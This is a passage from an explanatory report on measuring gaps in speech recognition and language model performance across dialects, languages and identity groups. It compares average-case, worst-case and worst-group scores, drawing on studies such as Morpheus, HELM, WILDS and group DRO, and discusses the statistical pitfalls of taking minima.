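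This first step is weaker evidence than it looks. Kolluri and colleagues report a p-value of 0.009 for Black speakers, but they tested seven groups. A standard correction multiplies the p-value by seven, giving 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also trained each version only once, and their test accounts for chance in the choice of recordings but not in training. BERT copies with nearly identical averages differed widely on particular kinds of sentence, so a second run might not show the same 0.9-point rise.

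The later widening is harder to attribute to chance. The gap between Black and Asian speakers grew at every step, from 13.5 points to 15.0, 18.0, 20.6 and 24.5. By then the average error rate had risen to 37.6%, so any developer would have seen that something was wrong, but not that the rate had risen almost twice as much for Black speakers as for Asian speakers. The average could still mislead a developer who relied on a fixed limit. Kolluri and colleagues treated a system as usable up to a 40% error rate. With six layers removed, the average was 32.0%, below that limit, but the rate for Black speakers was 42.8%.

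The largest Whisper model was the only one whose average error rate did not show the damage from removing layers at first. Removing two layers immediately raised the average by 2.3 points in the medium model and 10.8 points in the small one.

In the same study, LoRA, which adapts a language model by training a few added weights, reduced errors for every group and cut the unpruned system's average error rate from 21.6% to 17.7%. But the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to Asian speakers' rose from 1.99 to 2.20, so a change that helps every group can still leave the remaining errors less evenly spread.

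### Small and closing gaps

Pruning sometimes raised error rates by about the same proportion for each group. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the full system had an error rate of 11.1% for US accents and 15.8% for Indian and other South Asian accents. After Kolluri and colleagues removed eight layers, the rates were 17.8% and 24.8%. The gap grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points, but the ratio stayed at about 1.4. In Dutch, speakers from Belgium had between 1.1 and 1.3 times the error rate of speakers from the Netherlands at every stage. The average error rate also rose from the first cut in both languages, so it did not hide the decline in accuracy.

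The gap between two groups' error rates can be measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The point gap matters to someone who corrects transcripts by hand, since a 7-point gap means seven extra mistakes per 100 words. The ratio shows whether errors have become more concentrated on one group. The two measures can move in opposite directions. On Fair-Speech, the error rate for lower-income speakers started 5.9 points higher than for affluent speakers and ended 7.2 points higher, but the ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.24.

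A gap between groups can also narrow because results worsen faster for the better-served group. With the smallest Whisper, the error rate for Black speakers started at 2.03 times that for Asian speakers, and the ratio fell to 1.13 after eight layers were removed. By then, the average error rate was above 40%, and the rate for Black speakers was 2.85 times its starting value. An evaluator who reported only the ratio would have recorded an improvement. The gap between age groups on the largest Whisper narrowed for a similar reason, as the oldest speakers started with the most errors and their results worsened most slowly.

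### Gaps that change with the test

The same model can perform about equally well across languages on one test and very unevenly on another. In *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) compared three established multilingual benchmarks, which have fixed questions, with two new ones that they translated from English. One new test generates mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers in templates. The other gives instructions, and a program can check whether the model followed them. The researchers define the language gap as a model's accuracy in its best language minus its accuracy in its worst.

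Cohere markets Aya-expanse-32B for its command of many languages. Across English, French and Spanish, the model's gap averaged 5.89 points on the established benchmarks and 25.88 points on instruction following. The results for a second model, Qwen3-8B, also depend on the choice of test.

| Test | Task | Questions per language | Qwen3-8B's gap between English, French and Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
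| Belebele | Multiple-choice reading comprehension | 900 | 3.0 |
| M-MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | 13,062 | 4.8 |
| M-GSM | Mathematics, fixed problems | 250 | 14.4 |
| CL-GSM Symbolic | Mathematics, generated problems | 500 | 8.6 |
| CL-IFEval | Following instructions | 371 | 31 |

Qwen3-8B does about equally well in the three languages on Belebele, which tests whether a model can pick the right answer to a question about a passage. Following an instruction is probably harder because the model has to write in the language as well as read it. A company that wants a chatbot to draft letters in French would learn little from a reading test.

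Ojewale and colleagues also point out that the gap in mathematics was smaller on the new test. That may be chance, since the margin of error is about 7 points for the gap on M-GSM and nearly 5 for the gap on the new test. The instruction gap is far too large to be explained by chance.

Some of the instruction gap could still come from the test. The researchers translated the prompts with Google Translate. At least two native speakers per language then checked the results, but the reviewers noted that some overly literal wording remained. An automated compliance checker may reject a valid French answer if its rules fit English better. Models may also have seen some of the original English questions in training, which would inflate only their English scores.

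The pattern changes again for Yoruba, which has far less text online. On Belebele, where guessing gives 25%, every model scored below 32% in Yoruba, compared with roughly 80% to 93% in English. When the comparison includes languages like Yoruba, the gap tends to be larger on Belebele than on the instruction test. Which model looks best in Yoruba also depends on the test. The older Aya-23-35B beat both Aya-expanse-32B and Qwen3-8B on Belebele but lost to them on following instructions. All these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary models may do much better.

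### What a gap does not show about its cause

A gap shows that a system serves one group worse, but different faults can produce the same gap. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes causes at every stage of building and using a speech system. The training recordings may favour prestigious accents. Telephone compression may degrade women's voices more than men's. A system trained on people reading aloud may struggle with spontaneous speech. And if one group mostly calls from cheap phones and another from good microphones, the difference in devices may cause the gap.

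Attributes can also overlap, as dialect and spelling did in the filter example. On Fair-Speech, the full system did 3.3 points worse for men than for women, and pruning widened the gap to 11.1 points. Kolluri and colleagues analysed each attribute separately, so their scores can't show how much of an ethnic gap is due to gender.

To find the cause of a gap between groups, researchers have to hold other possible causes fixed. Kolluri and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognition systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap persisted when the researchers compared recordings of identical phrases, which ruled out differences in grammar and vocabulary and pointed to the part of the systems that interprets sounds.

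Yang ran a similar test on written dialect. Many suspect that models do worse on dialect because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, breaks up its spellings awkwardly. Yang made nine models read the dialect and standard versions of the ReDial problems one character at a time. If the splitting had caused the gap in scores between versions, the gap should have shrunk, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four. The tokenizer could still be partly responsible, because all nine models had learned from text split in the usual way. Yang trained no models, so these experiments can't show when in training the problem arises.

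Unfamiliar spelling does not fully explain the gap either. AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in one of Yang's comparisons, while random character changes and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. However, the character changes did not reproduce the added remarks and informal phrasing of the human rewrites.

Random seeds complicate comparisons between designs. If a developer trains one copy each of two models and finds that the second handles dialect better, the second design may be better, or the difference may come from the seeds. McCoy and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating several training runs of each design before attributing a success or failure to it. This is practical for a small classifier, but a buyer of a large commercial model usually has only the released copy, and can measure its gaps but can't tell whether another run would have had them.

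## Average-case and worst-case tests within one attribute

A score gap between two groups of real texts may come from any difference between them. To test a single attribute, an evaluator can instead rewrite each sentence in several ways that change only that attribute, such as spelling, and run the system on every version. Each sentence then has several scores, and the evaluator has to decide whether to keep the average or the lowest.

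### The general reliability test

Tan and colleagues cover both choices in one procedure, the general reliability test. It needs source sentences with known answers, a way to generate variants along one attribute, the system and a scoring function. It then handles the sentences one at a time:

1. Take a source sentence and the output that a good system should give for its variants. If the attribute ought to make no difference, this is the sentence's original label.
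2. Sample some variants of the sentence.
3. Run the system on each variant and score the outputs.
4. In an average-case test, keep the mean of the scores. In a worst-case test, keep the lowest score and store the variant that produced it.
5. After the last sentence, average the kept scores over all the source sentences.

With $n$ sentences, $k$ variants of each, and $s_{ij}$ as the score on variant $j$ of sentence $i$, the two results are

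$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\,s_{ij}$$

Suppose the company tests its comment filter on four sentences with five spelling variants each.

| Sentence | Variants passed | Kept in the average-case test | Kept in the worst-case test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0% |
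| 3 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Result | 17 of 20 | 85% | 50% |

The worst-case test treats sentences 2 and 3 alike, even though the filter failed on twice as many variants of sentence 3.

An average also lets gains cancel losses. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that non-malicious changes to a text made models' predictions better on some examples and worse on others. If a misspelling turned 5% of the filter's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, its average accuracy would stay the same, but its worst-case accuracy over the original and misspelled versions would be 5 points lower.

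Tan and colleagues adapted the worst-case test from adversarial attacks, which rewrite an input to make a system fail. Many attacks swap in words that a language model generates, so they can change vocabulary, grammar and tone at once. When such an attack succeeds, the evaluator cannot tell which change caused the failure, and the rewritten text may look unnatural. The worst-case test differs from an ordinary attack only in restricting the changes to one attribute. If every variant differs only in spelling, for example, a failure points to spelling.

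### Morpheus

Tan, Joty and colleagues had already built a test of this kind in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020). Their program, Morpheus, changes only inflections, the word endings and forms that mark tense or number, because second-language and dialect speakers often vary these. After Morpheus changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", a question-answering system that had correctly answered "2018" found no answer.

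Morpheus goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives in order. For each word, it tries the other forms of the same part of speech and keeps whichever increases the system's error most, then moves on to the next word with that change in place. It stops when the system fails completely. If that hasn't happened by the end of the sentence, it tries again from the last word to the first. For a sentence with ten such words and four forms of each, this greedy search needs at most 80 queries over two passes, while testing every version would take about a million.

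The scores in the table measure how much the words of each system's answers overlap with the correct answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. All the systems answered the same answerable questions, but two had also been trained on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions. The third column uses one random choice of inflections for each example, so it is a rough average-case test.

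| System | Original text | Random inflections | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| SpanBERT, trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 82.9 |
| BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |

Random inflections lowered the first SpanBERT's score by 0.3 points, and the worst ones that Morpheus found lowered it by 9. The systems trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost far more, because unusual inflections made them more likely to reply that the passage contained no answer. Translation scores fell the most. One English-to-French system initially scored 43.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Its score fell to 30.4 under random inflections and to 20.6 under Morpheus.

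These systems are obsolete, but researchers still use the method. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) trained translation models to handle sentences with one error, and used Morpheus to check whether its analysis held for sentences with several.

### HELM's fixed list of changes

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, Stanford's public comparison of 30 language models, which included worst-case scores. For each test example, HELM took the model's worst result over a set of mild changes, such as common misspellings, lower-case letters and contractions. A separate fairness score did the same with changes of dialect, gender or race. HELM used fixed changes because searching for the most harmful ones would have needed too many queries per model.

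Some models' accuracy dropped sharply on HELM's robustness test. TNLG v2, then the third most accurate model at answering questions about stories, fell from 72.6% to 38.9%. However, the robustness score does not isolate one attribute. In HELM's published example, a single variant lowercases a capital letter, contracts "what is", misspells "forecast" and replaces "optimal" with "best".

Worst-case scores need their own chance level. A system that guessed independently on each version of a yes-or-no question would score 50% on average, but only 25% in the worst of two versions and 12.5% in the worst of three. When judging whether comments that mention Black people were toxic, the model OPT had an ordinary accuracy of 51.3% and a worst-case score of 8.8%. The 8.8% therefore shows that OPT's answers were unstable, not that it did worse than guessing. The instability seems to have depended on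 the group, since on comments that mention white people OPT's score fell only from 50.8% to 24.3%.

### Results on newer models

In average-case tests, typing errors now tend to cause small losses. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), six models lost between 0.9 and 4.0 points on French text with heavy keyboard errors. Some models lose much more. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.3 points to typing errors. Its predecessor, Qwen2-7B, was the most accurate model on clean text but lost almost nine times as much. The test used only one random set of errors, so the gap might differ with another set.

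*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded. It applied each type of change to whole benchmarks and reported the type that lowered the average score most. Among changes to words, such as typing errors, split words and extra spaces, the worst type lowered the average by 9.4 points for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, 9.3 for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and about 6.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. The larger models were therefore still sensitive to these changes.

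*Brittlebench* averages over examples before it takes the worst type, so its figures are closer to worst-group scores and may understate the drop that the general reliability test would find. The same caution applies to *Trans-EnV* (2025), which rewrote six benchmarks into 38 varieties of English and tested seven models. Its largest average drops were 12.5% for a dialect and 46.3% for a kind of second-language English.

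The closest recent figures for scores that combine results on every version of an item come from restated theorems. *FormInv* (2026) found that DeepSeek V3 was 96.4% accurate overall but answered consistently across equivalent restatements for only 82% of theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered consistently for 50%.

### Whether the result is a lower bound

Tan and colleagues describe the worst-case result as a "valid lower bound" on performance for the attribute. That would be true if the test covered every possible variant. If the filter handles every spelling of half the sentences correctly, no mixture of spellings could bring its score on the full set below 50%.

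But the procedure only samples variants and may miss the one with the lowest score, so the lowest score it finds is an upper bound on the true worst-case score. Tan and colleagues' objection that hand-written tests overstate reliability therefore applies to their own test too, though a good search makes the error smaller.

The size of the error depends on how many variants the evaluator tries. Let $a_i$ be the chance that the system passes a randomly chosen variant of sentence $i$. With $k$ independent variants, the expected worst-case score is

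$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\,k}$$

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity Reliable@k and uses it for reworded questions. The table shows Reliable@k for two filters that are each right 95% of the time.

| Variants per sentence | Every sentence fails on 5% of its variants | 5% of sentences fail on all their variants |
|---|---|---|
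| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

A worst-case score of 77% therefore means little without the number of variants tested. The first filter will fail on almost every sentence if the evaluator tries enough variants, while the second fails on a fixed set of hard sentences however they are spelled. How quickly the score falls as $k$ rises shows which pattern a system is closer to.

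If $c$ of the $m$ variants of a sentence pass, the chance that $k$ variants drawn at random from the $m$ all pass is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$. An evaluator can use this to estimate the result of a test with fewer variants. Averaged over the four sentences in the example, it gives 85% for one variant, 72.5% for two, 62.5% for three, 55% for four and 50% for five. Two teams that tried 10 and 50 variants can compare their systems fairly by both reporting the score for 10.

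A worst-case score can be low simply because each case has many variants. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) counts a case as correct only if a model answers every question about it correctly, including questions with misleading premises. By this measure, models with strong average accuracy could score close to zero. The yes-or-no format has about 63 questions per case. If a model answered each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 63 right in only 4% of cases.

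Random sampling also misses rare failures. If one variant in a thousand breaks the filter, 20 random tries will find one only 2% of the time. A guided search like Morpheus does better, but it can get stuck when no single change makes the filter perform worse, even though two together would. It also needs a score that changes gradually, because if the evaluator can see only "right" or "wrong", most single changes make no visible difference and so can't guide the search.

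The harmful variants also differ from system to system. The variants that Morpheus found for SpanBERT lowered BERT's score from 93.1 to 87.5, but a search on BERT itself lowered it to 82.8. Testing BERT only on SpanBERT's variants would therefore have missed almost half of the drop. The harmful variants also change after retraining. When Tan and colleagues trained the weaker SpanBERT on altered inflections in 2020, it scored 85.2 on the variants found before retraining and 82.8 when Morpheus searched again. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues tested more than 20 models in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) and concluded that existing adversarial evaluations were easy to thwart and did not probe robustness deeply enough.

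The evaluator also has to decide how large a change may be. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), scores fell steadily as the rate of errors rose from 10% to 70%. Romanou and colleagues found that pairs of changes could lower the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested second-language grammar and typing errors separately and then together in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), because real texts often combine the two. An evaluator can copy that design, because separate lower bounds for spelling and grammar do not give a lower bound for someone who varies both.

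Even an exhaustive search covers only the variants that the generator can produce. Rule-generated African American English lowered scores far less than speakers' own rewrites did, so the worst score on generated dialect could be higher than the average score on text from real speakers. A high worst-case score shows only that the search found few faults within its budget and rules.

### Variants that change the right answer

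Taking the minimum makes a test very sensitive to faulty variants. Suppose 2% of the variants change a sentence's meaning, making its original label incorrect. With 20 variants per sentence, about a third of the sentences will have at least one faulty variant, so a perfect filter would score about 67%, compared with 98% in an average-case test. According to Tan and colleagues, early attacks on NLP systems often changed the meaning in this way, which made the attacks look more successful than they were.

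Morpheus lowers the risk of changing the meaning by keeping the root and position of every word. Its developers took 130 variants from each of two datasets, all of which had badly damaged a system's output, and asked three people whether each one had kept the original meaning. For the question-answering variants, 16% of judgements by native US English speakers were that the meaning had probably changed, compared with 7% among raters recruited without regard to their first language.

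Better checking can greatly reduce the problem. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues checked altered questions, mostly with a language model, and found that 99.8% still contained everything needed for the original answer. At that rate, only about 4% of sentences would have a faulty variant among their 20. Since the general reliability test stores the variant that determined each score, a person can also read only those variants, discard any faulty ones and recompute the minimum. For the filter, this means reading one variant per failed sentence rather than 20.

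*FormInv* suggests an easier way to spot faulty variants. All its models failed equally often, 22.2% of the time, on restatements that changed a connective, and some of those restatements turned out to be wrong. A variant that every model fails is therefore worth rechecking. A person should still make the final decision, because models that share a real weakness can all fail a valid variant.

### Variants that nobody would write

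An automatic search looks for text that hurts the system, whether or not people would produce it. Morpheus's developers acknowledged that it did not model real learners' errors and sometimes gave unrealistic results. Still, when native speakers checked the damaging questions, they thought only 14% had not come from a human, and they attributed most of the rest to second-language speakers or beginners. About half of the implausible variants came from replacing "is" or "are" with "am" or "been", so a simple rule against those swaps would remove many of them.

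Another answer is to use changes that people have made to real text. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) took alternative versions of passages from Wikipedia's editing history and tested language models on reading questions about them. The largest average decline was 22.24%, on the reading test DROP. Large declines therefore don't depend on artificial text. But an editor may change vocabulary, grammar and detail in one revision, so the cause of a failure is again unclear.

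### Variants that hardly ever occur

In a worst-case test, a model fails on a sentence if any variant spelling causes an error, whether it is the most common misspelling or a spelling that only one person in a million uses. Tan and colleagues see ignoring frequency as partly an advantage, because the evaluator only needs to know which variants are possible. An average-case test also requires knowing how often people use each variant, which is much harder to find out.

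Whether frequency matters depends on who chooses the variant. Someone who wants to post abuse can keep respelling a comment until the filter lets it through. The worst case is then close to what the company will face, and $k$ is the number of attempts the abuser is willing to make. Frequency matters for ordinary users because they do not choose the spelling that the filter handles worst.

Ordinary users do have habits, however. Suppose the five variants in the four-sentence example represent the habits of five writers. The filter fails on one version of sentence 2 and two versions of sentence 3. If these failures affect three different writers, the lowest score for any writer is 75%. If one writer's versions fail in both sentences, that writer gets 50%. In both cases, the average-case score is 85% and the worst-case score is 50%. For people with stable habits, the lowest score for any one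 habit is a better guide than the average-case or worst-case score. The worst-case score is only a lower bound on it.

### Measuring robustness without a minimum

*Measuring Robustness for NLP* (Yu, Khan and Xu, 2022) rejects the minimum altogether. Its example is a system that performs steadily in a million test cases and fails badly in one. A worst-case measure would rank this system as less robust than one whose results vary widely. The objection applies only partly to the general reliability test. That test averages over source sentences, so one failed sentence in a million would hardly change the score, but within a sentence, one bad variant determines the result no matter how many good ones there are.

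Yu and colleagues instead define robustness as consistency. They compute the variance of a system's scores and divide it by the mean, which they call the coefficient of variation (the usual definition divides the standard deviation by the mean). Their other measure starts from Chebyshev's inequality, a theorem that limits how many scores can lie far from the mean whatever their distribution. If $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance, at most a share $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ of the scores can be $\varepsilon$ or more away from $\mu$. The measure is the fraction of this allowance that the system uses up:

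$$\gamma = \frac{\Pr\big[\,|X-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]}{\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2}$$

A lower $\gamma$ means a more robust system. Yu and colleagues applied their measures to scores on texts from different domains, such as news and medicine, but the arithmetic also works for the four sentences. The sentences' scores of 100%, 80%, 60% and 100% have a mean of 0.85 and a variance of 0.0275. By the theorem, at most 69% of the sentences can lie 20 points or more from the mean. Only sentence 3 does, so $\gamma$ is 0.25 divided by 0.69, or about 0.36.

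As with the consistency score for AI agents, a system can score well by failing consistently. A filter that passed exactly one of the five variants of every sentence would have a variance of zero. Yu and colleagues accept this, but their measures therefore make sense only alongside an average.

Yu and colleagues' evidence comes from machine translation. Human judges compared four English-to-French systems two at a time and chose the more consistent one, and the measures matched their choices on five of the six pairs. This is weak support, because a random ranking of four systems would do at least as well about one time in six. In another comparison of four systems, the ranking by $\gamma$ matched the human ranking completely, while BLEU's agreement was 75%. But Yu and colleagues seem to have computed $\gamma$ from human scores in that comparison, which would give it an advantage over BLEU.

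## The worst-scoring group

Worst-group accuracy compares whole groups instead of variants of one sentence. It is the lowest of the group scores:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g a_g$$

In the dialect example, the lowest group score is 70% for the first filter and 90% for the second. An aggregate score is a weighted average of the group scores, so it can't fall below the lowest one, whatever the weights. The company could therefore promise a new customer at least 90% accuracy with the second filter without knowing the customer's mix of dialects. That promise assumes that every comment belongs to a tested group and that the filter does as well on each group as it did in the test.

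### From training method to benchmark

Sagawa and colleagues trained models with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group DRO keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. During training, it multiplies this weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over the next model update.

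One of their tests used MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues called MNLI. Contradictions in it often contain words like "never" or "nobody", so a model can do well by guessing "contradiction" whenever one appears. Sagawa and colleagues formed six groups by crossing the three labels with the presence or absence of such words. The smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, contains pairs in which the second sentence has a negation but follows from the first.

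With ordinary training, BERT scored 82.8% on average and 66.0% on its worst group. Group DRO raised the worst-group score to 77.7% and lowered the average to 81.4%. Group DRO worked only when training stopped early. With longer training, BERT fitted nearly every training example, so no group had a high loss to prioritise. Its worst-group accuracy on new examples was then 66.4%.

Worst-group accuracy became a standard benchmark score through *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. One of them, CivilComments, has about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and crowdworkers also marked the identities it mentioned. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Group DRO raised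 worst-group accuracy to 70.0% but lowered the average to 89.9%. The models are obsolete, but researchers still use the dataset and the score, for example in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

Much of that 36-point gap comes from label imbalance and has little to do with identities. Only about 11% of the training comments are toxic, so a model that labeled every comment non-toxic would be right about 89% of the time and miss every toxic comment. When Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, its worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%, less than a point below group DRO.

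Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found the same pattern more widely. On CivilComments, sampling each group equally often during training gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.0%, and discarding examples until the groups were equally large gave 71.8%, compared with 69.9% for group DRO. MultiNLI was the exception, with 78.0% for group DRO and 69.6% for the best balancing method. Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. Choosing by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the worst-group score by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

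Developers without group labels can instead choose the model with the best accuracy on its worst class, such as "toxic" or "non-toxic". *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found this surprisingly effective after training over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. It also found that improving worst-group accuracy can lower other measures, including worst-case precision. For a toxicity filter, precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, so a developer who looks only at worst-group accuracy could end up flagging too many harmless comments.

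### How the unit changes the verdict

Koh and colleagues split the comments that mention each of eight identities by label, which gives 16 groups such as "toxic comments that mention Christians". Without the split, two identities could have equal accuracy even if the model wrongly flagged harmless comments about one and missed abuse in comments about the other. The table shows results for a model trained with group DRO to balance the two labels. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two and the number of comments of each kind. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments.

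| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | All comments | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 88.4% | 75.1% | 86.4% | 81.8% |
| Female | 90.0% | 73.7% | 87.8% | 81.9% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Muslim | 80.7% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Other religions | 87.4% | 72.0% | 85.1% | 79.7% |
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
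| White | 73.4% | 78.8% | 74.9% | 76.1% |

When comments are grouped by identity and label, the worst-scoring group is toxic comments that mention Christians. When they are grouped by identity alone, Christian has the highest accuracy of the eight identities and Black the lowest, while LGBTQ has the lowest balanced accuracy. Some of these differences are small relative to the variation between training runs, which reached 4 points, but the Christian group's rank clearly depends on whether comments are also grouped by label.

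Anyone comparing published worst-group scores has to check how the groups were defined. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes its CivilComments score as the worst of eight subpopulations and compares it with DistilBERT's worst of 16, which are eight identities each split into toxic and non-toxic comments. If the new model's eight groups were not split this way, the comparison favours it, because the accuracy on an identity lies between the accuracies on its toxic and non-toxic comments.

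The score by identity and label treats a wrongly flagged comment and a missed toxic one as equally bad, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can also raise it just by making the model more or less strict. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) compared 36 alternative instructions for a language model that classifies these comments. The lowest of the 16 scores was usually for non-toxic comments about Black or white people, so it mostly rose when the model answered "toxic" less often. One instruction raised accuracy on non-toxic comments about Black people by 22 percentage points, but the share of toxic ones that the model caught fell from 82.4% to 60.8%. Balanced accuracy for that identity rose only from 67.7% to 67.9%.

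Marchenko and Somov therefore take the minimum of balanced accuracy over the identities. A developer can't raise this score just by making the filter stricter, but a group with 75% accuracy on both labels scores the same as one with 95% on one label and 55% on the other. A company deciding whether to release a filter would learn more from the two accuracies for each identity than from either minimum.

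The list of groups also depends on how much data there is. Koh and colleagues merged Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religious identities into "other religions" so that every group had at least 500 test comments. A very low score for one of these religions might not show in the merged figure. Koh and colleagues also had too few comments mentioning several identities to score them reliably.

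When each group is a single person, the lowest score will often reflect one unusual person. For a WILDS dataset of Amazon reviews, Koh and colleagues instead report the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, the level that one reviewer in ten falls below. DistilBERT predicted the right number of stars 71.9% of the time on average, but the 10th percentile was 53.8%, and accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%.

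Each reviewer had about 75 test reviews, so some of the spread is chance. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, the 10th percentile would still be 65.4%. But chance explains well under a third of the shortfall, because the variances of independent sources add, not their standard deviations. If true accuracies are roughly normally distributed, removing the noise would raise the 10th percentile by only about a point, to 55%.

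### Why the lowest score is too low on average

Suppose a filter is exactly 80% accurate on each of eight groups, and an evaluator tests it on 100 examples per group. Each score then has a standard error of 4 points, so some groups will score above 80% by chance and others below. The lowest of the eight scores will be, on average, about 1.4 standard errors below the true value, near 74%. The highest will be almost as far above, so the expected gap between the best and worst groups is about 11 points even though the true gap is zero.

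The table shows the expected minimum when every group truly scores 80%.

| Number of groups | 100 examples each | 400 examples each | 1,600 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| 8 | 74% | 77% | 79% |
| 16 | 73% | 76% | 78% |

A filter will therefore tend to look worse on an attribute with 16 groups than on an attribute with two, even if it performs equally well on every group. The bias almost disappears when one group is clearly the worst. If one of the eight groups had a true score of 60%, it would have the lowest measured score in nearly every sample, and its measured score would be correct on average.

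*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that common summaries of group differences, including the highest score minus the lowest, exaggerate the true differences for this reason. Intervals for these summaries usually come from the bootstrap, which redraws the test examples at random, with repeats, and recalculates the summary each time. Redrawing adds more noise, so the intervals tend to be too high and often miss the true value.

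Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of the group scores and subtracting the part that comes from sampling:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{SE}_k^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $a_k$ the score of group $k$ and $\bar a$ their mean. In the eight-group example, both terms average 16 squared points, so the estimate is zero on average, as it should be. For bootstrap intervals, the sampling noise is subtracted a second time. On an income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups and the corrected one did not. But the variance doesn't identify the worst group, so it can't replace the group scores.

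An evaluator can get an unbiased score for the apparent worst group by using half of the test set to find it and the other half to score it. But each half has fewer examples, so the evaluator may pick the wrong group. Shrinking the group scores toward the overall average before picking the worst reduces the noise, but it makes a group that really is much worse than the others look better than it is.

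### Testing whether a new prompt helps the worst group

The bias matters more when a developer tries many versions of a system and reports the best one. Companies often build a classifier by giving a language model an instruction, called a prompt, and using software to search for a better prompt. Claims that the new prompt helps the worst-served group are usually based on the gain in the worst-group score. Marchenko and Somov tested what that gain measures.

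They started with a simple prompt for each of three tasks: detecting toxicity on CivilComments, contradictions on MultiNLI, and toxicity in six languages. They compared each prompt with prompts found by several search programs and with 11 one-line edits that changed only how strict the model should be. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered every test question. Within each task, every group had about the same number of examples of each label, so no group's score was noisier because it had fewer examples. The table gives scores and gains in balanced accuracy.

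| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 identities | 10 genres | 6 languages |
| Test examples | 3,584 | 4,991 | 2,907 |
| New prompts | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Worst group with the original prompt | White, 66.5% | "Verbatim", 83.8% | Amharic, 72.1% |
| Largest worst-group gain | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Average largest gain from chance alone | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
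| Probability of so large a gain by chance | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |

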